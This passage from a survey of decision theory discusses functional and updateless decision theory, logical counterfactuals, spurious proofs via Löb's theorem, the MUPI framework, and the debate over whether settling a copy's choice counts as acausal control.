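A harder problem is that a sufficiently contrived relabelling can map almost any process onto almost any other. *Pragmatic FDT* therefore counts an isomorphism only if the agent can find it, check it and gain by acting on it. To check one, an engineer can confirm that two machines run the same code and that no hardware fault interferes. Someone who cannot see inside a process can test it on many inputs and look for one where its output differs from the other's. Randomised trials can reveal whether a supposed predictor is tracking people's decisions or a superficial trait correlated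 with them. If an agent finds no isomorphism worth exploiting, she falls back on CDT. Nobody has proposed a usable isomorphism between a person's brain and the US economy, so she need not treat the economy as an instance of her algorithm.

Besides being inconvenient, contrived mappings can't tell an agent anything new, which is a good reason to exclude them. A reader's reply to *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, which restates MacAskill's objection, proposes that two processes are linked if knowing one output helps someone work out the other. To map her decision to the movements of an economy, an agent would have to know both already, so the mapping can't help her work out either one. The French simulation passes the test because she can learn the translation before she knows her choice.

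These replies save FDT's verdicts in the standard cases, but they make the link depend partly on what the agent knows and can check. *Pragmatic FDT* accepts that agents with different abilities may rightly decide differently. This dependence on the agent fits poorly with the idea that subjunctive dependence is a relation in the world, as causation is usually thought to be. Yudkowsky and Soares are less committed to that idea than their terminology suggests. They say they refer to a shared logical object only to simplify the exposition, and take no position on what computations ultimately are.

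Abram Demski replies to MacAskill's essay that other theories also need facts about computation. For example, anyone who thinks that suffering depends on which computation a brain carries out must be able to say which computation that is. Demski agrees that an account would fail if it implied that nearly every process runs nearly every algorithm, and he calls this one of the main obstacles to a satisfactory theory. His argument will appeal to people who hold a computational view of the mind, but others can reply that the shared problem makes both theories doubtful.

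### The person and the part that decides

If the link requires only a shared function, there may be far more instances of an agent's decision procedure than copies of the agent. Nate Soares, who helped develop FDT, distinguishes a whole person from the part of her that makes a given decision. A duplicate of her entire mind in an identical setting would do everything she does, even draw the same doodle on a whiteboard. Such duplicates may never exist. But to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, she needs only another instance of the procedure that makes that decision, which is much smaller than a mind and much more common.

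Soares illustrates this with Omicron, the little sister of Omega, the usual name for Newcomb's predictor. Omicron cannot tell what someone will draw, but she can easily predict whether that person will take one box. Her head contains the few steps of reasoning that lead the person to take one box, but nothing that corresponds to the whole person, with their memories and sensations. The contents of the box depend only on those steps.

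Two very different people can also share a procedure. In a stag hunt, two hunters catch a stag only if both go after it, while either can catch a hare alone. Soares imagines playing a game with the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that a little arithmetic shows to have this structure. Both notice the structure, do the same calculation, reason briefly about the other player and reach the same conclusion. If each instead had to draw a picture to make a child laugh, with a bonus for identical pictures, they might both aim for something obvious, but their pictures wouldn't match, because Carlsmith's drawing would depend on many things about him that are not true of Soares. Soares says that in the stag hunt the shared calculation controls both players and neither controls the other, which is part of the wider dispute over what acausal control is.

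The way a person makes a choice also affects how much of her psychology it depends on. Someone who settled her view of Newcomb's problem long ago may apply a short rule that many others use. Fewer processes will match someone who is still wavering, because her choice depends on her temperament and on whichever argument she heard last. Vladimir Nesov warns that an agent can lose her link to some instances by thinking too much. A predictor with modest abilities may be able to follow a short line of reasoning but not a long one.

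Acausal influence requires only a shared decision procedure, not duplicate agents, which makes it less exotic but harder to establish. An agent can recognise a duplicate by inspection. To know that a stranger shares her procedure, she must know how the stranger thinks about this problem, because people who do the same arithmetic can still disagree about what to do with the result.

### When the instances receive different inputs

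Even perfect copies may not see the same things. Suppose the twins in the prisoner's dilemma wear hats, one red and one blue, and each sees only her own. They run the same algorithm on different inputs, as two identical calculators might work on different sums.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's formalisation of FDT, the agent sets her algorithm's output for one particular input, as in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. If she wears a red hat and her twin wears a blue one, she sets the output for "red", while her twin's act depends on the output for "blue". If her graph has no arrow between these two variables, she must hold her twin's act fixed, and the dominance argument for defecting applies again merely because their hats differ.

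The reply to *Not Even Wrong* that proposed the test for links also shows how an agent could establish that the colour of her room is irrelevant. In its example, one twin sits in a red room and the other in a blue room. Suppose that the agent's program cooperates in the red room, and consider the complete record of the steps by which it does so. If the program treats the colours alike, swapping "red" and "blue" throughout gives another valid record, in which the program cooperates in the blue room. The same argument works for defecting, so the two outputs must match. If the agent liked red and let this affect her choices, the swapped record would not be valid. The reply also allows the twins to run on different programming languages, one of which reverses the roles of capital and small letters, since translating between them never changes what a program does.

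Other inputs aren't interchangeable. Suppose each room has a light that comes on if the other twin has already chosen, without showing what she chose. The first twin to choose sees the light off, and the second sees it on. Swapping "on" and "off" in a record of the second twin's reasoning would turn a true belief about who chose first into a false one. If the algorithm ignores the order, the light doesn't affect what either twin can infer about the other's choice. But an algorithm could cooperate when the light is off and defect when it is on, and then a twin who sees it on can't infer that the other made the same choice she is about to make.

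The agent can avoid this difficulty by choosing a policy, a rule that gives an act for each input, instead of an act for the input she has. Both twins follow the same policy, so she can compare the policies by their results. The results below assume she is equally likely to choose first or second.

| Policy | First twin | Second twin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
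| Cooperate only if the light is off | $0 | $1,001,000 | $500,500 |
| Cooperate only if the light is on | $1,001,000 | $0 | $500,500 |
| Always defect | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Always cooperating is best on average, but a twin who has seen that the light is on would do better under the second policy. This reasoning therefore works only if she ranks the policies as she would have before seeing it.

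In the twin dilemma, the best policy has both instances act alike, but in other problems it has them act differently. For example, two copies, numbered 1 and 2, must each choose option A or option B without communicating, and each receives $10 if they choose different options. If the copies don't know their numbers, they can do no better than each toss a coin, which succeeds half the time. *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* notes that if they do know their numbers, copy 1 can choose one option and copy 2 the other.

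According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, the first version of Wei Dai's theory sometimes fails to coordinate instances, a problem Dai found himself. It considers one output at a time, for the input the agent has actually received, so in this case copy 1 must guess what the algorithm returns for the input "2". Without some reason to expect A or B, she values both options at $5, and so does copy 2. If they break the tie alphabetically, both choose A and get nothing. An agent who compares whole policies has four to choose from, two of which guarantee the prize. Both copies can then use the same tie-breaking rule to settle on "A if 1, B if 2". Yudkowsky and Soares likewise prefer a version of FDT that chooses among policies, although they state the theory in terms of acts.

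Instances of an algorithm share a mapping from inputs to acts, so an agent who chooses for all of them need not choose the same act for each. She can infer what another instance does from her own act only if she also knows that instance's input.

### Choices that determine which instances exist

Nesov points out that an agent's policy may also determine which instances of her algorithm exist. A grandfather might decide to have children only if he expects his grandchildren to take one box in Newcomb's problem. A grandchild's existence then depends on the choice she makes when she faces the boxes.

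In Nesov's other example, distant rooms are numbered 1 to 5 on the outside, and copies of an agent inside them write a whole number on a blackboard. A room has an occupant only if its number is within 1 of the number the agent's algorithm returns. If the algorithm returns 3, copies in rooms 2, 3 and 4 each write a 3. If it returns 5, only rooms 4 and 5 have occupants. If it returns 7, all five rooms are empty and nobody writes anything.

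An agent in this position can't first list her instances and then decide for them, because which instances exist depends on her decision. A single instance can't determine the rest either, since it might not exist if she chose differently. For this reason Nesov prefers to identify the agent with the algorithm, which has an output for the problem even if no instance exists to compute it.

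## Supposing that a fixed algorithm had answered differently

An agent who identifies herself with her algorithm chooses by comparing the outputs it might return. But a deterministic algorithm returns only one output for a given input, and that output is a mathematical fact, like the sum of 6288 and 1048. If her algorithm returns "one box", it could not have returned "two boxes" for the same input. To evaluate taking both boxes, she still has to work out what would happen if it had. This is a logical counterfactual, meaning that she reasons from a logically impossible premise.

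Ordinary counterfactuals don't have this problem. To decide whether a match would have lit if someone had struck it, philosophers often consider the possible world most like ours in which someone strikes it. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill tries the same method on a false sum. The laws of nature depend on mathematics, so the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336 would have radically different laws, and perhaps no atoms or anything of value. Alternatively, every statement would be true in that world, because every statement follows from a contradiction. Neither world would help the agent decide which boxes to take.

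Demski and Garrabrant (2019) also conclude in *Embedded Agency* that most existing accounts of counterfactuals don't work for logically impossible suppositions. Conditional probabilities don't help an agent that already knows what it will do, because they are undefined for any act it is certain not to perform.

An agent that is still deliberating doesn't know what its algorithm will return, and several attempts to make sense of logical counterfactuals rely on that ignorance.

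### An agent that proves what would follow

Vladimir Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) starts from Vladimir Slepnev's model of Newcomb's problem. A program called world() computes the agent's winnings. It contains the agent's program, agent(), which returns 1 for one box or 2 for both. In one version it also contains the predictor's program, agent2(), which always returns the same number as agent() but may have quite different code. None of these programs takes any input, so their code alone determines how much the agent wins. Nesov calls them constant programs and asks how an agent could control one.

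His answer is that the agent can read the code without knowing the result. It searches for proofs of statements such as

(agent() = 1 → world() = 1,000,000) and (agent() = 2 → world() = 1,000)

and its program then returns the number with the higher payoff, in this case 1. Nobody has to tell the agent that the prediction depends on its choice. If it can prove that agent2() matches agent(), then whatever it supposes about its own output carries over to the predictor's. This is an advantage over FDT's graph, in which someone has to draw that arrow by hand.

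The formula's weakness is its arrow. In logic, "P → Q" is false only if P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false. If the agent takes one box, then "taking both boxes yields $1,000" is true, but so is "taking both boxes yields a billion dollars." An agent that could prove it would not take both boxes could therefore prove that taking both yields any payoff at all.

Nesov replies that this normally can't happen, and Will Sawin, a reader, explains why. Suppose the agent proved that it would take one box. It could then prove that it would not take both, and hence that taking both would pay an enormous sum. Its program would then make it take both, contradicting the first proof. A sound proof system proves only truths, so an agent with enough time to extend its proofs never finds a proof of its own choice. Until it acts, each option looks to it like a consistent description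 of a possible world, although only one option is consistent.

### Proofs that make themselves true

This protection fails if a proof about the agent's choice can itself bring about that choice. Demski and Garrabrant's example is an agent that may take either $5 or $10 and cares only about money. Let A be the amount it takes and U the amount it ends up with, which is always the same. The agent searches for a proof of a statement of the form

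(A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y)

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

One would expect it to take the $10, but if it searches for long enough, it always takes the $5. The explanation is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a system can prove that P would be true if it were provable, then it can prove P. With □P for "P is provable", the theorem is

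□(□P → P) → □P

Let P be the statement that taking $5 yields $5 and taking $10 yields nothing. Suppose P is provable. The agent will eventually find a proof, see that 5 is greater than 0, and take the $5. The first half of P is then true, because the agent has $5. The second half is also true, because the agent didn't take the $10 and a conditional with a false antecedent is true. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's proof system can carry out this argument, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

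Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The proof contains no error, but its conclusion is true only because the agent acts on it. Thinking for longer doesn't help, and the agent never discovers its mistake because it never takes the $10.

This agent is unusual because it takes the $5 if it finds any proof in favour of doing so, and takes the $10 only by default. An agent that looked for short proofs first and acted on whichever it found would take the $10, because the straightforward proof is very short. But Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, pointed out in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) that a programmer could add a long calculation to the part of the universe that pays $10. The straightforward proof would then have to work through the calculation, so the agent might first find a spurious proof that ignores it. If that part of the universe paid nothing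 instead, the agent might even make the right choice because of a spurious proof.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, identifies the step that makes these proofs possible. The argument infers that the agent will find a proof because one exists, and the agent can draw that inference only if it knows enough about its search order. Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) reports Nesov's remedy, an extra step in the agent's program known as "playing chicken with the universe". Before the agent compares payoffs, it looks for a proof that it will not perform some act, and if it finds one, it performs that act at once. The proof's conclusion would then be false, so a sound system contains no such proof. The agent therefore can't derive a spurious payoff for an act from a proof that it won't perform it.

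Benson-Tilsen proves that, for a class of simple agents that know their search order, only an equivalent strategy guarantees the best result. For each act, the agent must first look for a proof that the act yields the highest payoff imaginable. If it could prove that it would not perform some act, it would also prove that the act had this payoff, and so would have a reason to perform it. He does not find this remedy wholly satisfactory, because the agent sabotages its own self-knowledge and might delete this step if it could rewrite its code. The agents in his proof also have a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reveals whether any given statement is provable.

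Playing chicken also does not remove every misleading implication. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent for which one possible test of implications fails. The test is to trust an implication if its proof is much shorter than any refutation of its "if" clause, because a refutation of a false supposition can be used to prove that the supposition implies anything. In the example, act 2 pays 5. Act 1 pays 10 if Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, is consistent, and 0 if it is not. The agent performs act 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves that act 1 pays 10.

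The following argument can be carried out within arithmetic. Suppose the agent performs act 1. Then arithmetic must prove that act 1 pays 10. It also proves that the agent performs act 1, because running the program would confirm it. So it proves that the agent receives 10, and hence that arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system proves its own consistency, so arithmetic is inconsistent and act 1 pays 0. Arithmetic thus proves "if act 1, then 0", even though act 1 would pay 10 if arithmetic is consistent, as mathematicians believe. Arithmetic can't prove that the agent won't perform act 1, because that would also prove its own consistency. The bad implication therefore doesn't depend on a proof that the agent won't perform the act, which is the kind of proof that playing chicken prevents.

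Another response is to make the agent slightly uncertain of what it will do, so that no act has probability zero. The conditional probabilities then exist but may be misleading. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Going right is then evidence of insanity and the harm it brings, so the agent goes left. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes a similar agent that would take the best act only if cosmic rays had damaged it. Conditional on taking that act, it would pay a significant sum to have itself reset.

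An agent could instead learn the results of its actions by occasionally trying each one at random. But an action taken rarely and at random may have different results from the same action taken habitually. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer may overlook a theft that would occur only as a random experiment, but would not hire an agent that steals routinely. An agent that learned from its experiments would conclude that it benefits from stealing.

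### Forgetting what one has seen

FDT uses a graph instead of proofs, and its agent sets the node for her algorithm's output. *Operationalizing FDT* works out what should then happen to the rest of the graph, with Parfit's hitchhiker as its test case. In this problem, a traveller is dying in a desert. A driver who is good at predicting people offers to take her to town if he expects her to pay him on arrival. He takes her there, and she now has to decide whether to pay. Rescue is worth 1,000 to her, and paying costs her 1.

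If the FDT agent sets the node "Does my algorithm pay?" to "yes", the driver rescues her and she pays, so she gets 1,000 − 1 = 999. If she sets it to "no", the driver leaves her in the desert and she gets 0. She therefore pays. Her calculation lets her location vary with her output, even though she can see that she is already in town.

In an ordinary causal graph, setting a node means cutting the arrows that lead into it and then conditioning on the chosen value. One could also require the agent to first forget anything she has observed downstream of the node. This makes no difference to a CDT agent, because everything downstream of her act is in the future and she hasn't observed it yet. It does matter in a logical graph, because the traveller has already observed "I am in town", which is downstream of the algorithm's output.

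An agent may also leave the incoming arrows in place, so there are two choices to make and four possible theories.

| | Keep downstream observations | Forget downstream observations |
|---|---|---|
| Cut incoming links | Logical version of CDT: pay 999, refuse 1,000 | Logical version of CDT that forgets: pay 999, refuse 0 |
| Leave incoming links | EDT: pay 999, refuse 1,000 | EDT that forgets: pay 999, refuse 0 |

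An agent who remembers that she is in town assumes she has been rescued whether or not she pays, so she refuses to pay unless she has committed herself in advance or chooses as if she had. Cutting the incoming links does not change her answer. An FDT agent pays because she forgets that she is in town, a step that FDT's formula does not mention.

The two theories that forbid updating can still disagree. Suppose an agent finds a proof, early in life, that she will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money is not logically upstream of her death. If she leaves the incoming links in place, burning it is still evidence that she will live, so she burns it. If she cuts them, burning it makes no difference to her chance of living, so she keeps it. *Operationalizing FDT* leaves open which theory is better and suggests that the situation may be impossible. Both theories forbid the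 agent to update on her observations, to avoid double counting, so it is hard to see how she would come to know what the proof shows.

### Which logical facts are upstream

These rules assume that some logical facts are upstream of others. In Newcomb's problem, it seems natural to say that the predictor fills the box because the algorithm returns "one box", not the reverse. *Operationalizing FDT* proposes defining this direction the way statisticians often do for ordinary causes, by looking at which variables become independent once the values of others are known. It suggests three possible sources for the probabilities this requires.

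The simplest source of the graph is the agent's own uncertainty about logic. An agent with limited time has to assign probabilities to claims it hasn't yet proved or refuted, and the pattern of dependence among those claims may reveal the graph. But the pattern disappears once the agent knows the facts. To recover it, the agent would have to return to an earlier state of ignorance, or erase a fact while remembering how it bears on others, and there is no general method for doing either.

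Another suggestion is to use a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. Its earlier stages record the probabilities it assigned before it had worked out the answer. The graph might then depend on which stage the agent used.

The last suggestion doesn't require ignorance. The algorithmic mutual information of two strings X and Y is

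I(X; Y) = K(X) + K(Y) − K(X, Y)

where K is the length of the shortest program that produces a string, or both strings together. It is positive if describing them together takes less than describing them separately. By analogy, two logical facts depend on each other if their shortest proofs have parts in common, or, since people are often confident of things they can't prove, if the best informal arguments for them do. One reader objected that this captures only positive dependence. A proof of one statement can make another easier to prove but never harder, whereas one event can make another less likely.

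Even a complete set of probabilities may fit several graphs with arrows in different directions. *Operationalizing FDT* replies that real graphs contain so many variables that some further dependence will usually settle the direction. For now, however, it recommends that the agent start with an intuitive guess at the graph and revise it until it fits the probabilities. This is more than Yudkowsky and Soares offered, since the agent can find out that a graph is wrong, but it still relies on intuition where one-boxers and two-boxers disagree.

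### The guaranteed payoff

Many people will think it absurd for a hitchhiker who is already in town to reason as though she might not be there. MacAskill bases an objection on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who knows for certain what state the world is in and what each act would yield should choose the act that yields most. The hitchhiker in town seems to be such an agent. She can keep her money or give it away, and according to FDT, she should give it away.

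In MacAskill's own, harsher example, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it, and Right is empty but costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of her and put the bomb in Left if and only if the simulation took Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases and left a note saying that the prediction was Right. CDT and EDT agents take Right and pay the $100. An FDT agent supposes that her algorithm returns "Left", in which case the simulation almost certainly took Left too and there is no bomb. If she values her life at D dollars, Left has an expected cost of D/10²⁴, which is less than $100 as long as D is below 10²⁶, so she takes Left even though she can see the bomb in it.

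Soares denies that FDT gives up a guaranteed payoff. A causal decision theorist might also say that cooperating in the twin prisoner's dilemma gives up a certain $1,000, but this treats "I defect and my twin cooperates" as possible. Soares thinks it is impossible, and that "I am in town and do not pay" is just as impossible in Parfit's hitchhiker if the driver predicts accurately. Both sides agree that an agent should take the best available outcome, but they disagree about which outcomes are available.

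Soares gives the example of someone who is offered either a cookie or a bonk on the head, and is told that they are going to choose the bonk. Taking the cookie would contradict the description of the problem, so the description has to include what happens in that case. The hitchhiker's problem does include this, since a traveller who would not pay dies in the desert. Soares extends the argument to fallible drivers by separating the case in which the driver reasons correctly from the case in which he does not. All the theories agree that the traveller should keep her money in the second case, so any disagreement must be about the first.

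Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher to whom Soares was replying, suggests that an objector would next say that the claim "if I refused to pay, I would be dying in the desert" is false when made in front of a cash machine. To the objector, saying something false about what would happen is worse than giving odd advice about rationality. Soares accepts that this is a fair objection to his view, unlike the charge about guaranteed payoffs. But he maintains that the claim is true, since nobody has ever been accurately predicted to pay, reached the town and then refused.

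That fact shows that an accurate prediction, a rescue and a refusal never all occur together, but not which of the three would have been missing if this traveller had refused. Carlsmith points out that she might reason, "If I refuse, then the driver was wrong about me, so I should refuse." Soares answers that she would be treating the driver's accuracy as something under her control. He adds that a traveller who reasons this way will expect drivers to leave her in the desert, and would pay beforehand to become someone who reasons differently. As with commitments made before Newcomb's predictor arrives, a causal decision theorist can accept this and still refuse to pay once she is in town.

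MacAskill's principle therefore can't refute FDT unless we first decide what the agent may hold fixed. In terms of the logical do-operator, MacAskill keeps the observation that there is a bomb in Left, while an FDT agent forgets it before she compares her options. Her approach is easier to defend in the twin dilemma, where she has not seen her twin's choice and so has no such observation to forget.

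### Cooperation without logical counterfactuals

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) try to get copies to cooperate without supposing that a fixed program returned something else. Most theories of learning agents give an agent hypotheses about its surroundings and treat its own policy separately. In their framework, MUPI, each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent and everything it does. The agent doesn't know which universe it is in, so it doesn't know which policy it is running, and its own actions are evidence about both.

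In the simplest version, with deterministic universes, an agent with history h gives an act a the value

Q(h, a) = Σ_λ w(λ | h, a) · Q_λ(h, a)

where λ ranges over the universes, w(λ | h, a) is the agent's probability for λ once it adds a to its history, and Q_λ(h, a) is how well things go for it in λ. Suppose that an agent in the twin prisoner's dilemma has only two universes left to consider, one in which both copies cooperate and one in which both defect. When it considers cooperating, it rules out the universe in which both defect and expects $1,000,000. When it considers defecting, it expects $1,000. It cooperates, acting as if its choice decided which universe it lives in, although the actual universe was fixed all along.

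The agent compares universes that are both possible as far as it knows, so it doesn't reason from a contradiction. Meulemans and colleagues have to assume that the agent gives every policy some probability, because otherwise some of the conditional probabilities would be undefined. They don't have to assume that it can read its twin's code. The agent initially gives simpler universes a higher probability, and a universe has a shorter description if the agents in it share parts of their programs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such an agent's initial beliefs always include some link between its own policy and its environment.

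Meulemans and colleagues describe MUPI as a form of EDT, which limits how far it can replace FDT. A MUPI agent conditions on its whole history, so in the hitchhiker problem it would remember that it was already in town and would not pay the driver. MUPI is also an idealisation that no computer could run. For agents to predict one another consistently, they must all consult the same imaginary oracle, whose answers are fixed in advance to be consistent with each other.

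Something like the $5 and $10 problem also arises when an agent reasons with probabilities. A MUPI agent may believe that departing from its usual policy would be strong evidence that it lives in a bad universe. It then never departs from the policy, so it never learns that the belief is wrong. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy, in any environment, some set of beliefs makes that policy look best. An agent that sometimes acted at random could escape such beliefs, but a random act might also disable it permanently.

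## Whether settling a distant choice is control

Whether a MUPI agent that cooperates with its copy controls anything beyond its own act depends on what control is.

An agent has causal control over an outcome if intervening on her act would change the outcome while everything upstream of the act stayed the same. In the notation used for causal graphs, there are two acts a and b for which

P(outcome | do(Act = a)) ≠ P(outcome | do(Act = b))

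Someone who writes on a whiteboard has this kind of control over it. If her hand had moved differently, different words would have appeared, but her upbringing and the ink in the pen would have been the same.

In a looser sense, an agent controls an outcome if it always turns out as she chooses. A correlation alone is not enough, because the man in Nozick's story could pick his career by tossing a coin, and the link between scholarship and the gene would disappear. Defenders of acausal control mean a match between choice and outcome that holds whatever the agent chooses and for whatever reason, even though her act doesn't cause the outcome. They have to show that such matches exist and that agents should consider them when deciding what to do.

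### The two whiteboards

Joe Carlsmith argued in 2021 that such matches exist and that agents should act on them. The agent in his main example is a deterministic computer program that wants money only for itself. Two copies of it run far apart on identical inputs, which include a simulated room, a whiteboard and some markers. Each copy can either send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself.

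His first premise is that the copies always match. If the agent wants certain words to appear on the distant whiteboard, it can write them on its own whiteboard. If someone offered it ten million dollars to make the boards differ, it would fail, because every trick it tried would also occur in the other room. Tossing a coin would not help, since a coin inside the simulation lands the same way in both places.

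The second premise is that only matching outcomes are available. The agent can get a million by sending the money or a thousand by keeping it, and nothing else. Carlsmith complains that CDT evaluates the options with sums that nobody should expect to receive. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that its copy will take the thousand. Then

U(send) = 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

U(take) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

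But an agent that sends the money will receive a million, not $10,000.

The program returns only one answer, so only one of the two matching outcomes is consistent with its code. If "available" meant consistent with the code, the agent would have nothing to choose between. The premise is more plausible if "available" means that the agent can't rule the outcome out before it has finished deliberating. At that stage, it can rule out every mismatch but neither match. A causal decision theorist can accept this and still deny that an agent should compare only the outcomes it can't rule out.

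Carlsmith therefore compares the case with ordinary choice in a deterministic world. He accepts compatibilism, the view that people can choose freely even if earlier events determine what they choose. Suppose the program was copied on Monday and the copies choose on Friday. What the program would do with Friday's inputs was already determined on Monday. A traditional argument against free will is that if the past and the laws of nature permit only one act, an agent who was free to act otherwise would have to be free to choose the past or the laws, which is absurd. Carlsmith accepts that the first freedom would require the second, but he holds that the agent is free to choose either act, so he concludes that it is in some sense free to choose what Monday's program was going to return.

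This does not mean that the agent changes the past, because Monday's program never switches from one output to another. If the agent sends the money on Friday, it was already true on Monday that the program, given those inputs, sends the money. Someone who had kept a sealed copy since Monday could run it afterwards and watch it make the same choice. The philosopher Arif Ahmed similarly suggests that decisions are less like forks in a road than like choices between roads that were separate all along.

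In a deterministic world the future is as fixed as the past, yet people still decide what it will contain. An event can therefore be fixed and still be under an agent's control. However, an agent's act causes some later events and no earlier ones, so a compatibilist can hold that an agent controls only what she settles by causing it.

### Practising with play money

Carlsmith's other argument, which he takes from Drescher, is about Newcomb's problem. Before facing the real boxes, the agent practises with play money as often as she likes. Box B is full whenever she takes it alone and empty whenever she takes both. The predictor is right even when she reaches for one box and lunges for the other at the last moment, or decides by whether a sentence she has just made up contains an odd number of letters. She comes to feel that she can simply decide what the box contains. Carlsmith expects that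 when the real money appears, she will think she has played this game before.

A two-boxer will answer that she could have had another thousand dollars in every practice round, and Carlsmith says he has no deep response to that. But besides producing a feeling, the exercise tests whether a correlation persists when people act for arbitrary reasons. In one version of the smoking lesion case, half the population has the lesion, and an agent restarts her life a million times, deciding each time not to smoke. If she has the lesion in about half of those lives, the original correlation came from people's usual reasons for smoking, and it gives her no reason to refrain. If she never has it, her choice seems to determine whether she is born with the lesion, and refraining looks less foolish.

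Few real predictors would pass this test, since anticipating someone's whims takes a very detailed model. A predictor might be accurate only when the money is real and the agent is trying to win it. Carlsmith thinks the agent should still take one box in that case, but he admits that the sense of control is weaker.

### Evidence, algorithms and words

Causal decision theorists can explain the feeling of control. Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, describes two boxes, Lefty and Righty, that always contain the same amount. An accurate predictor put $100 in each if it foresaw that the agent would take Lefty, and $10 in each if it foresaw that she would take Righty. An evidential decision theorist would pay up to $90 to take Lefty. But suppose a friend can see inside. Whether the friend sees $100 or $10 in each box, the agent would get the same amount from either, so paying for Lefty wastes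 money. As the agent leans towards Lefty, she rightly becomes more confident that the boxes hold $100. Gallow thinks she is controlling her own opinion and mistakes this for control over the money.

In the whiteboard case, the friend, having seen what the copy did, would likewise tell the agent to take the thousand, whichever choice the copy had made. This does not refute Carlsmith, because the friend assumes that the copy's act stays fixed while the agent's varies. If the friend passed the advice on, the agent would also have an input that its copy lacked, and their choices might no longer match. But cooperating does have a real drawback, because the agent has to reject advice that it knows would come from a better-informed friend who wanted it to be rich.

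Soares agrees that the agent should cooperate, but he takes the same view of the copies as of the players in his stag hunt: the shared algorithm controls both, and neither controls the other. He compares this to someone who uses a calculator to find out whether 7 divides 1331 and bets on the answer. Later, another person checks whether 1331 is prime, which involves the same division. Soares thinks it would be odd to say that the longer calculation caused the bet, and just as odd to credit a whole person with filling Newcomb's box when the predictor followed only her decision algorithm. If two copies are alike in every respect, he says "you" refers to both of them, so one person writes on both whiteboards and no influence has to travel between the copies.

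On this account, an algorithm affects only what comes after one of its instances. The box in Newcomb's problem is full because the predictor worked through the algorithm and then put the money in. Soares replaces a mysterious influence between rooms with ordinary causation running forwards from each instance. It remains unclear how an abstract algorithm can control anything, unless "controls" means only that both acts subjunctively depend on it.

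Some of this disagreement is about words. Carlsmith identifies with his whole self, so if a squid-like creature ten light years away ran his decision algorithm, he would feel that he was controlling something other than himself. He finds Soares's way of talking coherent and is not much attached to his own. Soares grants that the question may depend on how people define "you". Carlsmith takes a similar attitude to "rational". Taking both boxes is rational on a causal reading of "if" and taking one is rational on an evidential reading, and he doubts that much is gained by asking which is really rational.

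There is a good case that the dispute over "control" is merely verbal, since everyone in the debate expects the same words on both whiteboards and the same sums in both accounts, and no observation could show who is right. But if people stopped using the word, they would still have to press a button, and some would send the million while others took the thousand. Carlsmith also recognizes that it would be too convenient to call CDT wrong and then answer attacks on his own view by saying that everybody has their own way of choosing.

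### Control within a world and between worlds

Vladimir Nesov uses the terms differently. By "ambient control", which he also calls logical control, he means deciding how one's own possible world turns out. In his example, if a bully can tell in advance that a person would fight back, the person's decision affects whether the bully attacks, and all of this happens in a single world. Nesov reserves "acausal control" for controlling one possible world from another, which he regards as a special case of logical control.

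XOR blackmail is an example of control between worlds: refusing to pay doesn't help an agent whose house has termites, but the same policy prevents her from getting the letter in the world where the house is sound. In Nesov's terms, the twin dilemma and Newcomb's problem involve only ambient control, while Carlsmith calls both acausal.

The distinction matters because someone might accept one kind of control without the other. She might cooperate with a twin who is as real as she is, but refuse to give anything up for a world she knows is not actual. Even ambient control is easy to exaggerate. Wei Dai objected to the bully example, arguing that a bully cannot read or simulate his victim's mind. Deciding to fight therefore barely changes what the bully expected, while the fight itself may hurt the victim badly.

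### Bets on the past and on the laws

Ahmed had already used determinism to attack CDT directly. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, he imagines that Suzie must either raise or lower her hand. She believes that the past and the laws of nature determine what she will do, and that she is still free. Let P be the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, and the actual laws of nature together determine that she now lowers her hand. Each choice commits her to a different bet on P.

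| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand (Bet 1) | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Lower hand (Bet 2) | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

If Suzie lowers her hand, P is true and she wins $1. If she raises it, P is false and she loses $1. Ahmed concludes that she should lower it. But nothing she does now affects the state of the world in 10 million BC, so a causal decision theorist gives P the same probability q whichever act she considers:

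U(raise) = 10q − (1 − q) = 11q − 1

U(lower) = q − 10(1 − q) = 11q − 10

By CDT's calculation, Suzie does $9 better by raising her hand, so CDT recommends a bet she is certain to lose over one she is certain to win. The calculation relies on Lewis's account of counterfactuals. To imagine Suzie acting differently, Lewis keeps the past as it was until just before the act and then allows a small violation of the laws of nature, such as one extra neuron firing.

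In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, Schwarz says the case looks to him like Newcomb's problem, with P in place of the prediction, and that raising the hand seems the better choice. He suspects that Ahmed's presentation makes lowering it look better than it is. If P were only the claim that the past causes Suzie to lower her hand, she could make P false by raising it, and CDT would also recommend lowering it. If the bookmaker settles the bet by watching her hand, her winnings depend on her hand and not on the distant past. These are fair criticisms of the example's wording, and they leave the right choice as contested as it is in Newcomb's problem.

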